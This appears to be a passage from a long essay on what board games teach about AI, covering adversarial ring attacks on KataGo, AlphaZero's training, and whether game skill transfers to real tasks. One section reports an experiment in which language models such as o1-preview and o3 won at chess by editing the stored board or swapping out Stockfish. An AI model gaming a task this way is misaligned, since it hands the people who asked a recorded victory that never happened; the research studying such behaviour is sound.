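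| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
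| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All these attacks used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An adversary that exploited it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder, and some attacks fail when the defender searches more. One adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. People can still carry out several of the attacks by hand, though not always against a program at full strength. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version running with almost no search.

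According to its training log, KataGo had its first official release with transformer networks in July 2026 and switched to using them for self-play from late August. The attacks in the table are older than these networks, so the win rates may not apply to the new versions, but the transformer program's 78 per cent loss rate is a reason not to assume the new design solves the problem. In August 2026 the former world number one Ke Jie reportedly said on a livestream that deliberately clumsy, chaotic play now beats the best programs, even when they start with nine extra stones. The source is 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user-uploaded post on a news site. It contains no game records and refers to AlphaGo, which the public can't play against, so it is weak evidence about the current KataGo.

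### What the defeats say about Lantz's argument

KataGo behaves as Lantz described, but his explanation may still be wrong. It can lose the same way a thousand times partly because its network doesn't change between games. A person who forgot every game as soon as it ended might do the same, but would still be playing Go.

The nine-round experiment is also a problem for Lantz's argument. It gave the defender a mechanical version of what he thinks is missing, because training changed the defender whenever it lost. By the end it rarely lost to attacks it had met before, but it still lost to new variations on the ring. A human beginner who hears about the trick once can watch for rings of any size. The program seems to lack a general concept of a ring, and better training might supply one without giving it any awareness of the game as a whole. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the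 cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake.

Lantz is more convincing about who notices the losses. KataGo's developers saw that it was losing, cared, and changed its training. By the standard that makes the casino a player, the developers and the program together are the player here. Anyone who deploys such a system therefore needs people who will notice when it fails, which is easiest in a game like Go, where defeats are obvious.

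Lantz's friend can fairly say that losing to a silly trick is bad performance, so performance remains the measure. But performance depends on the opponent. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking captures how good they are. KataGo's years of victories over strong players did not expose its weakness to the ring, because strong players don't play that way.

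### Language models that changed the game

The adversary's play was strange but legal, so it really did win at Go. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, describes a different kind of victory. Specification gaming is another name for reward hacking. In the experiment, which the Berkeley group Palisade Research first published in 2025, language models played chess against Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero had beaten. Each model submitted its moves through a small program, but it could also run commands on the computer that stored the game.

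The prompt gave the model the task "to win against a powerful chess engine" by submitting moves through the program. It also included instructions to look around, start a game and play Black, along with more general advice, such as trying straightforward approaches first.

In some runs the model played chess normally, and in others it interfered with the game. In one run, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that playing a standard game "may not be sufficient". It then altered the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and Stockfish resigned. In other runs, a model replaced Stockfish with a weaker engine or started a second copy of Stockfish to suggest moves.

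The researchers recorded such attempts in 36 per cent of 123 runs with o1-preview and in 88 per cent of runs with o3, a later OpenAI model that never won by ordinary play. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, also made them. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, made none, though they often failed to operate the set-up properly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none until the researchers added lines to the prompt stressing that the engine was exceptionally strong.

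Newer models have replaced all of these, and the rates come from a single task. The automatic judges that classified the runs disagreed in up to a quarter of cases, so the researchers checked the reasoning models' runs by hand. The experiment shows that some models would do this with fairly little encouragement, but it does not show how common such behaviour is elsewhere.

o1-preview altered the position to produce an arrangement of pieces that counts as won, which is roughly what Suits calls the pre-lusory goal of chess. But the rules exclude that method, so it didn't reach the lusory goal, which is winning. Stockfish's resignation doesn't change this, just as a trophy doesn't make the lying golfer a winner.

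The runs in which the model used a second copy of Stockfish are harder to classify, because every move, including the checkmate, could be legal. Tournaments forbid outside help, but that rule governs how people compete, and nobody had told the model that it applied. Bondarenko and colleagues count these runs as hacking, so their totals include some behaviour that breaks no rule about how the pieces move.

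### Whether "win" was a clear instruction

One can object that the model was asked to win but not told how. In one run, the model itself wrote that there were "no explicit restrictions against modifying files". A human programmer given access to a computer, an unbeatable opponent and an invitation to look around might take the task for a hacking puzzle in which changing the file is the intended solution.

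Bondarenko and colleagues respond that they used a realistic prompt and avoided pushing the models too hard. They also tried less suggestive wordings. When they no longer called the engine "powerful", o3 tampered less often but didn't stop. When they removed the invitation to look around, o3 paid less attention to the scoring program but started its own copy of the engine twice as often. They concede that their instructions were needlessly complicated and that a simpler set-up would be more convincing.

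This is a good answer to the suspicion that one or two words caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models understood tampering to be forbidden. None of the alternative prompts told the model to leave the files alone, which would have helped to show whether the models misunderstood the rules or disregarded them. Bondarenko and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which language models ran a simulated trading company. When the prompt told the models never to trade illegally, insider trading fell to under 5 per cent of runs. An explicit ban might have similarly reduced tampering in the chess games.

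Suits's account gives the researchers some support. Someone who asks a friend to win at chess doesn't need to add "by legal moves", because without the rules there is no such thing as winning at chess. But people also talk of winning contracts and lawsuits, where the result is worth having even if the winner behaved badly. A model that alters the board treats a chess victory as that kind of result. Whether it misunderstood the request or ignored part of it, the person who made the request gets a file recording a victory that never took place.

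### When the software doesn't enforce the rules

Programmers of ordinary chess software never had to worry about how a program interpreted the word "win", because it could do no better than play the strongest legal move. A language model with access to the whole computer can also win by forbidden means, which AlphaZero could not do. The argument that a program can neither keep nor break the rules therefore holds for AlphaZero but not for such a model, at least as far as behaviour goes.

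o3 usually took the shortcut, and o1 left the game alone. That doesn't make o1 a player in Suits's sense. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards against such behaviour, and it is also possible that o1 never hit on the idea. From the outside, all of these look the same as accepting the rules of chess for the sake of the game. For most practical purposes the motive doesn't matter, provided that the restraint holds up in situations nobody has tested.

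The simplest remedy is to store the game where the model can't change it, so that the software enforces the rules again. This works well for chess because the model only has to submit moves. But suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to shorten its waiting list. The agent needs permission to edit the list, which also lets it delete patients who are still ill. The hospital can forbid such deletions and check for them, but it can't make them impossible without also preventing the agent from doing its job. It therefore has to rely partly on the agent not to delete those patients, and winning chess games under enforced rules, however many, is not evidence that the agent can be relied on in this way.

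## What Go and chess supply that the world does not

A board game provides a learning program with several things ready-made, and enforced rules are only one of them. The others become clear when we follow AlphaZero's training step by step. The examples below come from Go, except where chess makes a point clearer.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero relies on a *full view of the state*. In Go, its input is a stack of 17 grids, each the size of the board. Eight show where the player's own stones are now and where they were on the previous seven turns, eight do the same for the opponent, and the last shows whose turn it is. Chess takes 119 grids, some of which record facts that can't be read from the current arrangement of pieces. For example, a king that has already moved can no longer castle, and a position that occurs for the third time is a draw. The input therefore includes grids for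 castling rights, repetitions and moves without progress. These grids can be filled in because nothing in chess is hidden from the players.

A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, turns this description into two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, *p*, with an entry for each possible move. The other is a number, *v*, between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move. In Go, the list has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* gives 4,672 entries, which cover every way a piece might move from every square. The software sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. This method requires a *closed list of moves*.

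The network's probabilities are a first estimate. AlphaZero improves on them with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. During training it runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one promising move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the running average of every move along the way.

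At each branch, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves at that branch. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives *c* as 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653) / 19,652), which rises only to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

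The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has tried move A 90 times with an average of 0.6 and move B ten times with an average of 0.5. The network gave A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25. A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.79, so the search tries B next despite its lower average. If B's average stays at 0.5, five more tries bring its score just below A's, and the search returns to A.

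Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise when the game is over. An error in any of these would make the whole search tree unreliable, so AlphaZero needs *known rules*, meaning it can compute exactly what every move leads to.

AlphaZero's training games come from self-play, starting with a network whose values are random. The designers add some noise to its choices so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore. It played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Training this way requires *free restarts*, so that the software can set up a new game instantly; *rules that never change*, because lessons from early games might otherwise be wrong by the time of later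 ones; and *no harm from losing*, because one side loses every game that isn't drawn, and at first both play terribly. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told Quanta Magazine (2018) that the strategies behind such programs were "almost a blast from the past", with more computation added. More computation helps this much only where it can be used to play more games.

When a game ends, the software applies the rules and records the result, *z*, as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training needs an exact and undisputed result, but it need not be the result human players would reach. In a Go position from the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the Tromp-Taylor rules that computers use give White points that a human would see are lost. The first adversary against KataGo exploited this difference. AlphaZero's designers also declared chess games that went on too long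 to be draws. Such choices are partly arbitrary, but they don't harm training as long as everybody accepts them before play begins.

The last step adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *k*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>

The first term compares the network's estimate with the result. If the network gave a position 0.6, the term is (−1 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup>, or 2.56, if the player lost and 0.16 if the player won. In the second term, *π*(*a*) is the share of the search's simulations that tried move *a*, and the sum runs over all moves. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those shares, so the network learns to predict without searching what the search took 800 simulations to find. The third term, where *k* is a small constant, discourages extreme values of the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*. The improved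 network then plays the next games.

A game's final result is a crude measure of any single move, since a brilliant move in a lost game counts as part of a loss. Over millions of games such errors largely cancel out, and the search also supplies a separate target for each move. The Dwarkesh Podcast contrasts these per-move targets with simple reinforcement learning for language models, where the difficulty is finding which of more than 100,000 word fragments led to the right answer. Language models can't easily use the same kind of search, because it depends on known rules and a closed list of moves.

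### What fails without each property

Without known rules, a program can't work out where an untried move would lead. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) considers a robot looking for the way out of a building. Predicting every camera image it might see over the next few hundred frames would be hopeless. But the robot can plan without knowing the colour of the bathroom tiles, as long as it can predict what matters for finding the exit.

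MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, learns to make predictions of this kind. One part of its network turns observations into an internal list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third produces move probabilities and a value from the list, as AlphaZero's network does from the board. The internal numbers need not describe the board, because training only pushes the predicted rewards, values and moves, up to five steps ahead, towards what real play and the search produced. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

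MuZero's results are the strongest evidence that the method can do without one of these properties, and Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped they would lead to uses in real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. But MuZero could still play as much as it liked on software that enforced the rules and supplied the legal moves at the start of each search. Because it had to learn the rules by trial and error, it relied more on being able to restart at will. The main version saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version that used less data also did well, but it still needed 39 days of play per game, which would be a long time to experiment on a hospital ward.

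The learned model is also least reliable for unfamiliar choices, where a planner most needs it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model generally can't evaluate policies accurately, and does worse the further they depart from the policy that gathered the data. MuZero plays well partly because its move probabilities keep the search close to choices the model has been trained on. Someone using a model learned from records of existing practice to improve on that practice needs accurate predictions about unfamiliar choices.

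Hidden information creates a different problem, which MuZero does not directly address. In poker, the best play depends on what the opponent can infer from it. A player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals them, so the player should sometimes bet heavily with weak cards too. A search therefore cannot value a position without also considering how the player would have acted with other cards.

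Poker programs deal with this through counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, for every situation as one player would see it, keeps a tally of how much better each action would have done, averaged over the cards the opponent might hold. This tally is called regret, and the program chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its policies over time approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that built on this method, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. It could do so because everyone knows what is in the deck. A player who holds two cards can list all 1,225 pairs that an opponent might have, whereas a doctor can't list everything that a patient's tests might have missed.

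When a list of moves doesn't cover every possible action, the best option may be missing from it. Engineers can handle a steering wheel by dividing its range into small steps or sampling angles. Neither method helps a court whose software offers only release, bail and detention when a text message reminding the defendant of the court date would have been enough. A language model could suggest the text message, since it can write anything, but somebody would still have to find out whether it was allowed and what effect it would have.

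Without an undisputed result, a programmer has no value to enter for *z*. The usual substitutes are a proxy objective and a score learned from people's judgments. Alex's Notes, a set of notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, mentions a personal assistant that may have to learn what its owner prefers. This is sensible when there is one owner, but when a patient, the patient's family and the hospital want different things, learning all their preferences does not settle whose should count.

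A learner that can't restart at will learns more slowly and can't compare two actions from the same starting point. After a patient receives one drug, for example, a doctor can't return them to their earlier state and try another. Simulators allow restarts, but they may omit something. Records of past decisions, such as hospital files, are real but show only the results of the choices people made. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Engineers can replay a recording of traffic as often as they like, but the other drivers in it won't react if the car does something new.

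Games offer both harmless failure and quick restarts, but a real-world task may offer only one of them. A wheat breeder may get only one result a year, but a failed test plot hurts nobody. A social network can test a change on millions of people in a morning, but the change may hurt some of them. When failure does harm, people restrict experiments to options that already look reasonable, or start in a simulator. These precautions are right, but they rule out AlphaZero's method of starting with random moves and learning by losing.

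When rules change, old experience becomes misleading. Canaan and colleagues report that AlphaZero has to train again even for a variation on a game it has mastered. Retraining is the normal remedy outside games too, and it works if new data arrive faster than the world changes. It works less well when the system itself causes the change. For example, if a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet street, the street fills with traffic and the app's information about it is soon wrong.

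### Five tasks compared

A well-known scheme in Russell and Norvig's textbook classifies tasks by features such as whether the agent can see everything, whether chance plays a part, and whether the world changes while the agent thinks. *Environment types*, a lecture slide, uses this scheme to contrast chess with driving a taxi. Chess without a clock is fully visible, does not change while a player thinks, and has a limited set of distinct positions and moves, whereas taxi driving has none of these properties.

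The scheme is useful for designing agents, but it can classify very different tasks as nearly alike. In Alex's Notes, poker and teaching English differ only in whether the situation can change while the agent is deciding what to do, which it can in teaching but not in poker. Yet programs have beaten professionals at poker, while teachers still disagree about what an English lesson should achieve. The table below therefore uses the properties that AlphaZero's training relied on.

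| Property | Chess | Poker | Driving | Intensive care | Bail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Physics gives a car's braking distance, but no formula gives a patient's response to a drug or a defendant's conduct after release. |
| Full view of the state | Yes | No | No | No | No | Poker hides cards from a known deck, while the other three tasks hide things that nobody can list. |
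| Closed list of moves | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | A car has a few controls, but doctors and courts can come up with new options. |
| Exact and undisputed result | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Crashes and deaths can be counted, but people disagree about how to weigh speed against caution, survival against suffering, or liberty against the risk of crime. |
| Free restarts | Yes | Yes | In simulation | No | No | Nobody can return a patient or a defendant to the moment before the decision. |
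| Rules that never change | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Roads change slowly, while treatments, diseases, laws and police practice can change within the life of a system. |
| No harm from losing | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | A program that loses at cards in training loses nothing, but a bad decision in the other three tasks can kill or imprison someone. |

Chess and poker differ in only one row of the table, but researchers needed a different family of methods to handle that difference. Intensive care and bail decisions lack nearly all of the properties listed. The entries are judgments about tasks as people usually describe them, and a narrower version of a task can have more of these properties. For example, parking in an empty car park is much more like a game than driving through a city at rush hour.

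### Older names for the gap

Scholars thinking mostly about people drew similar distinctions long before AlphaZero. Each of their terms refers to different properties, though people often use them interchangeably.

The statistician Leonard Savage wrote about *small worlds* in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg's two possible states and the three actions give six outcomes, which the cook can compare in advance. Savage called this approach "look before you leap", and thought it would be ridiculous to plan a whole life that way. Later writers call a situation a *large world* when nobody can list all its possible states, actions and consequences. Savage's distinction therefore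 concerns known rules and a closed list of moves, not difficulty. He thought nobody could plan a game of chess completely, but chess is a small world in the later sense because its rules determine every possibility.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if people find out promptly and accurately how their judgments turned out, and *wicked* if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues with his fingers and predicted that they would develop the disease. They did, because he was carrying it from one patient to the next, so each case seemed to confirm his skill.

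*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the idea more precise by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how those with low scores would have done. Bail data have the same gap, because nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have come back to court. Hogarth and colleagues add that a larger sample may not help when the mismatch is systematic. More records of people who were hired would not show how the rejected applicants would have done.

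Hogarth's distinction relates mostly to accurate results and to restarts, which let a learner see what the other choice would have led to. The distinction also helps explain KataGo's defeats. A well-specified setting makes a kind environment possible but does not guarantee one. Go has every property in the table, but KataGo's training games rarely contained the adversary's rings, so they did not match the games it later had to play.

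Daniel Kahneman's research had long shown expert intuition failing, while Gary Klein's had shown it working, but when they set out to write about their disagreement they found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they conclude that one should trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is predictable enough and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. The expert's confidence is a poor guide. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt sure he could tell who would do well after statistics from the training school had shown that his assessments were nearly worthless.

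Kahneman and Klein say an environment has high *validity* when it offers reliable cues. In *Expertise*, Collins gives the stock market as an example of low validity, because prices should already reflect what the public knows, and chess and poker as examples of high validity. Poker qualifies despite the luck involved because good play still wins more often. Validity requires stable links between cues and outcomes, so it corresponds most closely to rules that never change. The opportunity to learn corresponds to repeated attempts with a clear result.

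People can learn some tasks that are unlike games, so the table doesn't settle what is learnable. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The unit lacked nearly every property of a game, but the signs were regular and the nurses soon found out which babies had been ill. They also saw far fewer cases than AlphaZero played games. The example doesn't show that a program could do the same, and it is easier to check whether a baby had an infection than whether a treatment was the best one.

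Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, applies a similar idea to machines. His *stable-world principle*, from *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. He often cites the failure of Google Flu Trends, which from 2008 estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches. It had learned to associate flu with winter, and missed the swine flu outbreak that began in the spring of 2009. Gigerenzer and his colleagues later found that a rule using only the most recent count of visits to doctors would have predicted flu better. Go and chess fit the principle because their rules never change and they supply plenty of data.

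Hogarth and colleagues note that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. A regular seasonal pattern doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, though. Google's system tracked flu well in its early winters, but *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports that it overestimated flu in most weeks from August 2011, and that its estimates were about double the actual level in the winter of 2012–13.

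Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *ludic fallacy*, from *The Black Swan* (2007), is the mistake of treating uncertainty in life as if it were like the uncertainty in a game of chance, with known odds. Taleb's main example is a casino that had spent heavily on controlling gambling losses and catching cheats, but whose largest losses and threats came from elsewhere. A tiger mauled a star performer, a contractor tried to blow up the building, an employee failed for years to send in required tax forms, and the owner took casino money to pay a ransom for his kidnapped daughter. Better calculations about roulette would not have predicted any of these events.

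Taleb, like Savage's successors, is concerned with the entries missing from a list, but mainly with the rare ones that have enormous consequences. The casino story supports a warning about what models leave out, not a case against models, since the casino's calculations about roulette were correct and made it money every night.

### Every model leaves something out

All of these distinctions face the same objection, which is that every model simplifies, including the ones that work. The fact that a ward isn't really a small world counts against a model of intensive care only if what the model omits would change the decision. Savage's cook ignores the possibility that a guest is allergic to eggs, usually without consequence.

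*The Games We Play*, by Birhane and Sumpter, criticises the game model but contains a good example for the objectors. A standard model for predicting football results treats goals as random events whose rate depends on the quality of the teams. It leaves out passing, tactics and the rest of the play. Bookmakers still use it, and it predicts results better than their customers do. The omissions are harmless when bookmakers set odds, but they make the model useless to players deciding what to do with the ball.

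Weather forecasting also supports the objection, because counting the properties of Go and chess that it lacks would have made anyone too pessimistic about what a learning system could do. Forecasters can't observe the whole atmosphere or rerun the same day. In 2022, Birhane and Sumpter thought that systems which learn purely from data were best for the next few hours, and that models with physics built in were better for days or weeks ahead. Within about a year, GraphCast, a DeepMind system that learned from decades of weather records, was beating the leading physics-based forecast on most measures up to ten days ahead.

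The objection succeeds against any argument that goes straight from "this isn't a game" to "AI will fail at it". If a task lacks a property that Go and chess have, that is a reason to look for a specific failure and to check whether some substitute prevents it.

But someone still has to find out whether the omissions matter, and Birhane and Sumpter argue that there is no value-free way to know that they don't. That seems too strong for weather, at least once people have agreed on what they want to forecast. If a forecast leaves out something important about the atmosphere, forecasters of every school can find the error by checking the measured temperature. The argument is much stronger for bail. A model might leave out what a month in jail does to a defendant's job and children and still predict perfectly who returns to court. Court records would not show the omission, because the model's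 score doesn't count those harms.

An undisputed result therefore matters more than the other properties in the table. AlphaZero needed it for training, but people also need it to find out whether a model can work without the others. They can try a simplified model, compare it with what happens and correct it. Without an undisputed result, a model that leaves out something important can pass every test they give it.

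## Whether skill at games predicts skill at other work

Suits thought chess was as different from military strategy as golf is from chopping wood. He held that chess poses "purely topological problems", which concern the positions of pieces relative to one another, not politics or war. If he was right, a general's chess rating would not predict how well he commands an army.

People who ask whether a machine's skill at games predicts its skill at other work often confuse two claims. One is that a *method* that wins games can be reused for other tasks. The other is that a *system's score* at games predicts how well it will do other work. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with DreamerV3, a learning program. Its designers used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks, but the program learned a separate policy for each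 one.

In a more recent example, *Amber Eye*, by a programmer known as 8e9f, applies AlphaZero's techniques to *Slay the Spire*, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards and uses it to fight monsters. After about a month and 13.8 million practice games on a desktop computer, the engine won 90 games out of 100 on the highest difficulty setting. The method therefore worked in a game that involves a lot of luck, but the engine can only play *Slay the Spire*. Its wins are good evidence that the method can be reused, but they give no reason to think that a system that is good at games will be good at anything else.

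### Chess players and schoolchildren

In 1973 Herbert Simon and the psychologist William Chase showed people a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but hardly any better when the pieces were placed at random. The masters had learned thousands of patterns, which helped only where those patterns occurred.

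Burgoyne, Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance. Suits was therefore a little too dismissive, but someone hiring a strategist would learn very little from the candidates' chess ratings.

Whether learning chess makes people better at other things is a separate question. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of schoolchildren. Children who had chess lessons did better on tests of schoolwork and reasoning by about a third of a standard deviation, a respectable gain for a school programme. But almost all the studies compared chess with ordinary lessons, so the children may have gained from having a new activity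 and an enthusiastic teacher, which draughts or drama might have provided just as well.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet reviewed chess, music and memory training and found that better-designed studies showed smaller benefits. A randomised trial in 100 English primary schools, published in 2016, found no difference in mathematics a year after the chess lessons ended.

The modest correlation in adults probably exists because people use some of the same general abilities in chess and at work. We can't assume that a program has any such abilities. Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, makes this point about language exams. People who take one already use language every day, so the exam only has to measure a specialised part of an ability they clearly have, whereas a program may have only the abilities it needed to pass. AlphaZero's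 chess network is an extreme case, because it was trained only on chess. Language models have learned from a vast range of text, so their scores at games and at other work could well have a common cause, but we can only find out by experiment how closely the scores are related.

### The blocks world

Researchers once hoped to reach general intelligence by studying very small worlds. In 1972 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proposed studying problems inside "micro-worlds" in which a program could learn to operate. The most famous was the blocks world of SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It controlled a simulated arm above a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. A person could type instructions in ordinary English, and SHRDLU would move the blocks, answer questions about them, explain why it had moved one, and ask what an ambiguous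 instruction meant.

SHRDLU seemed to show real understanding on a small scale, but enlarging its world proved extremely difficult. The program could identify "the big red block" because it had a complete list of the objects on the table and their properties. In a real playroom, the blocks belong to somebody, and a child may be halfway through building a castle with them. A programmer would have had to enter all such facts by hand, along with how they affect one another.

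The philosopher John Haugeland explained in 1985 why the comparison with physics was misleading. Physicists can ignore friction when they study motion, because a real wheel behaves almost like a frictionless one and they can add friction later. But leaving everyday life out of a theory of common sense removes most of what the theory is meant to explain. Haugeland writes, in a passage quoted by Schlangen, that the blocks world approximates a playroom "more as a paper plane approximates a duck".

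Today's language models can easily discuss who owns the blocks and whether a child would mind losing them. They learned this mostly from text that people have written about ordinary life, not from getting better at stacking blocks, so their success isn't evidence that skill with blocks carries over to ordinary life. Nobody could have predicted how SHRDLU would fail in a playroom from its performance on its table, because the table contained none of the things that would make it fail.

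### Testing models on many games at once

One answer to the blocks world is to use so many games that no important ability is left out. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI systems with people on "all conceivable human games", those people might design for other people to enjoy. They argue that people invent games partly to prepare for life, and have passed useful skills down the generations through them. If so, a system that could quickly learn any human game would have most of the abilities people need.

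Suits held almost the opposite view, that people invent games to exercise abilities for which ordinary life has no use. Both views fit some games. Hide-and-seek may well prepare children for something, but it is hard to say what golf prepares anyone for. Even a game that imitates a real activity can leave out the hard part. Monopoly is about property, but skill at it is poor evidence that someone would be a good property developer.

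Ying and colleagues started with 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. A language model wrote simplified versions, which people then played and corrected. Each game had to be playable within a few minutes, produce a numerical score and require little specialist knowledge. The researchers needed these conditions to compare players fairly, but the conditions also exclude work that takes months, depends on training or has no agreed measure of success, including much of the work in hospitals and courts.

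The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven AI models played all 100 games. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused each game every second while the model chose its next actions. The best model's overall score was 8.5 per cent of the median human's.

That figure is a geometric mean, which low scores pull down sharply, so it doesn't mean the model was about a twelfth as good as a person at a typical game. The researchers set the human median at 100 for each game and raised any score below 1 to 1 before taking the mean. A model that equalled the median human on half the games and got nowhere on the other half would score √(100 × 1), or 10. The models tested scored below 1 per cent of the human median on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and between 10 and 30 per cent on most of the rest. They had most trouble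 with games that required memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, since the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games.

These results, from models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are already old, and newer models play much better. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists that model's score as 99.9 per cent. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that within months the best general models went from barely winning at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest.

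*A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 5,734 independently made video games and found meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. All the models were ones that anyone can download, and most were small, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Because the games had no common scoring system, another AI model watched recordings and rated progress on a five-point scale. Its ratings were within one point of a human's 90 per cent of the time, while two humans' ratings were that close 93 per cent of the time.

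None of these experiments measured whether the models that did best at games also did best at other work. Hu and colleagues came closer in *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which compared models' scores at six video games with their scores on other tests, and concluded that each game draws on its own mixture of abilities. Correlations between game scores and other scores are hard to interpret because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects as well as a paid professional did. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5 per cent of projects to 15.8 per cent. Scores at *Slay the Spire* have risen too, but this shared trend doesn't help a hospital choose between two models released in the same month.

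Comparing models of about the same age is more useful, and their ranking can change even between closely related kinds of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on an index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on a similar index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If we can't tell from math scores which of two models is the better programmer, we should not expect to tell from video game scores which would be the better medical assistant.

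### Training on games to improve reasoning

Sala and Gobet's question about children, whether practice at games improves other skills, also applies to language models. *SPIRAL: Self-Play on Zero-Sum Games Incentivizes Reasoning* (2025) found that training language models by self-play on simple games, including noughts and crosses and a tiny version of poker, made them better at mathematics problems, although the training had contained none.

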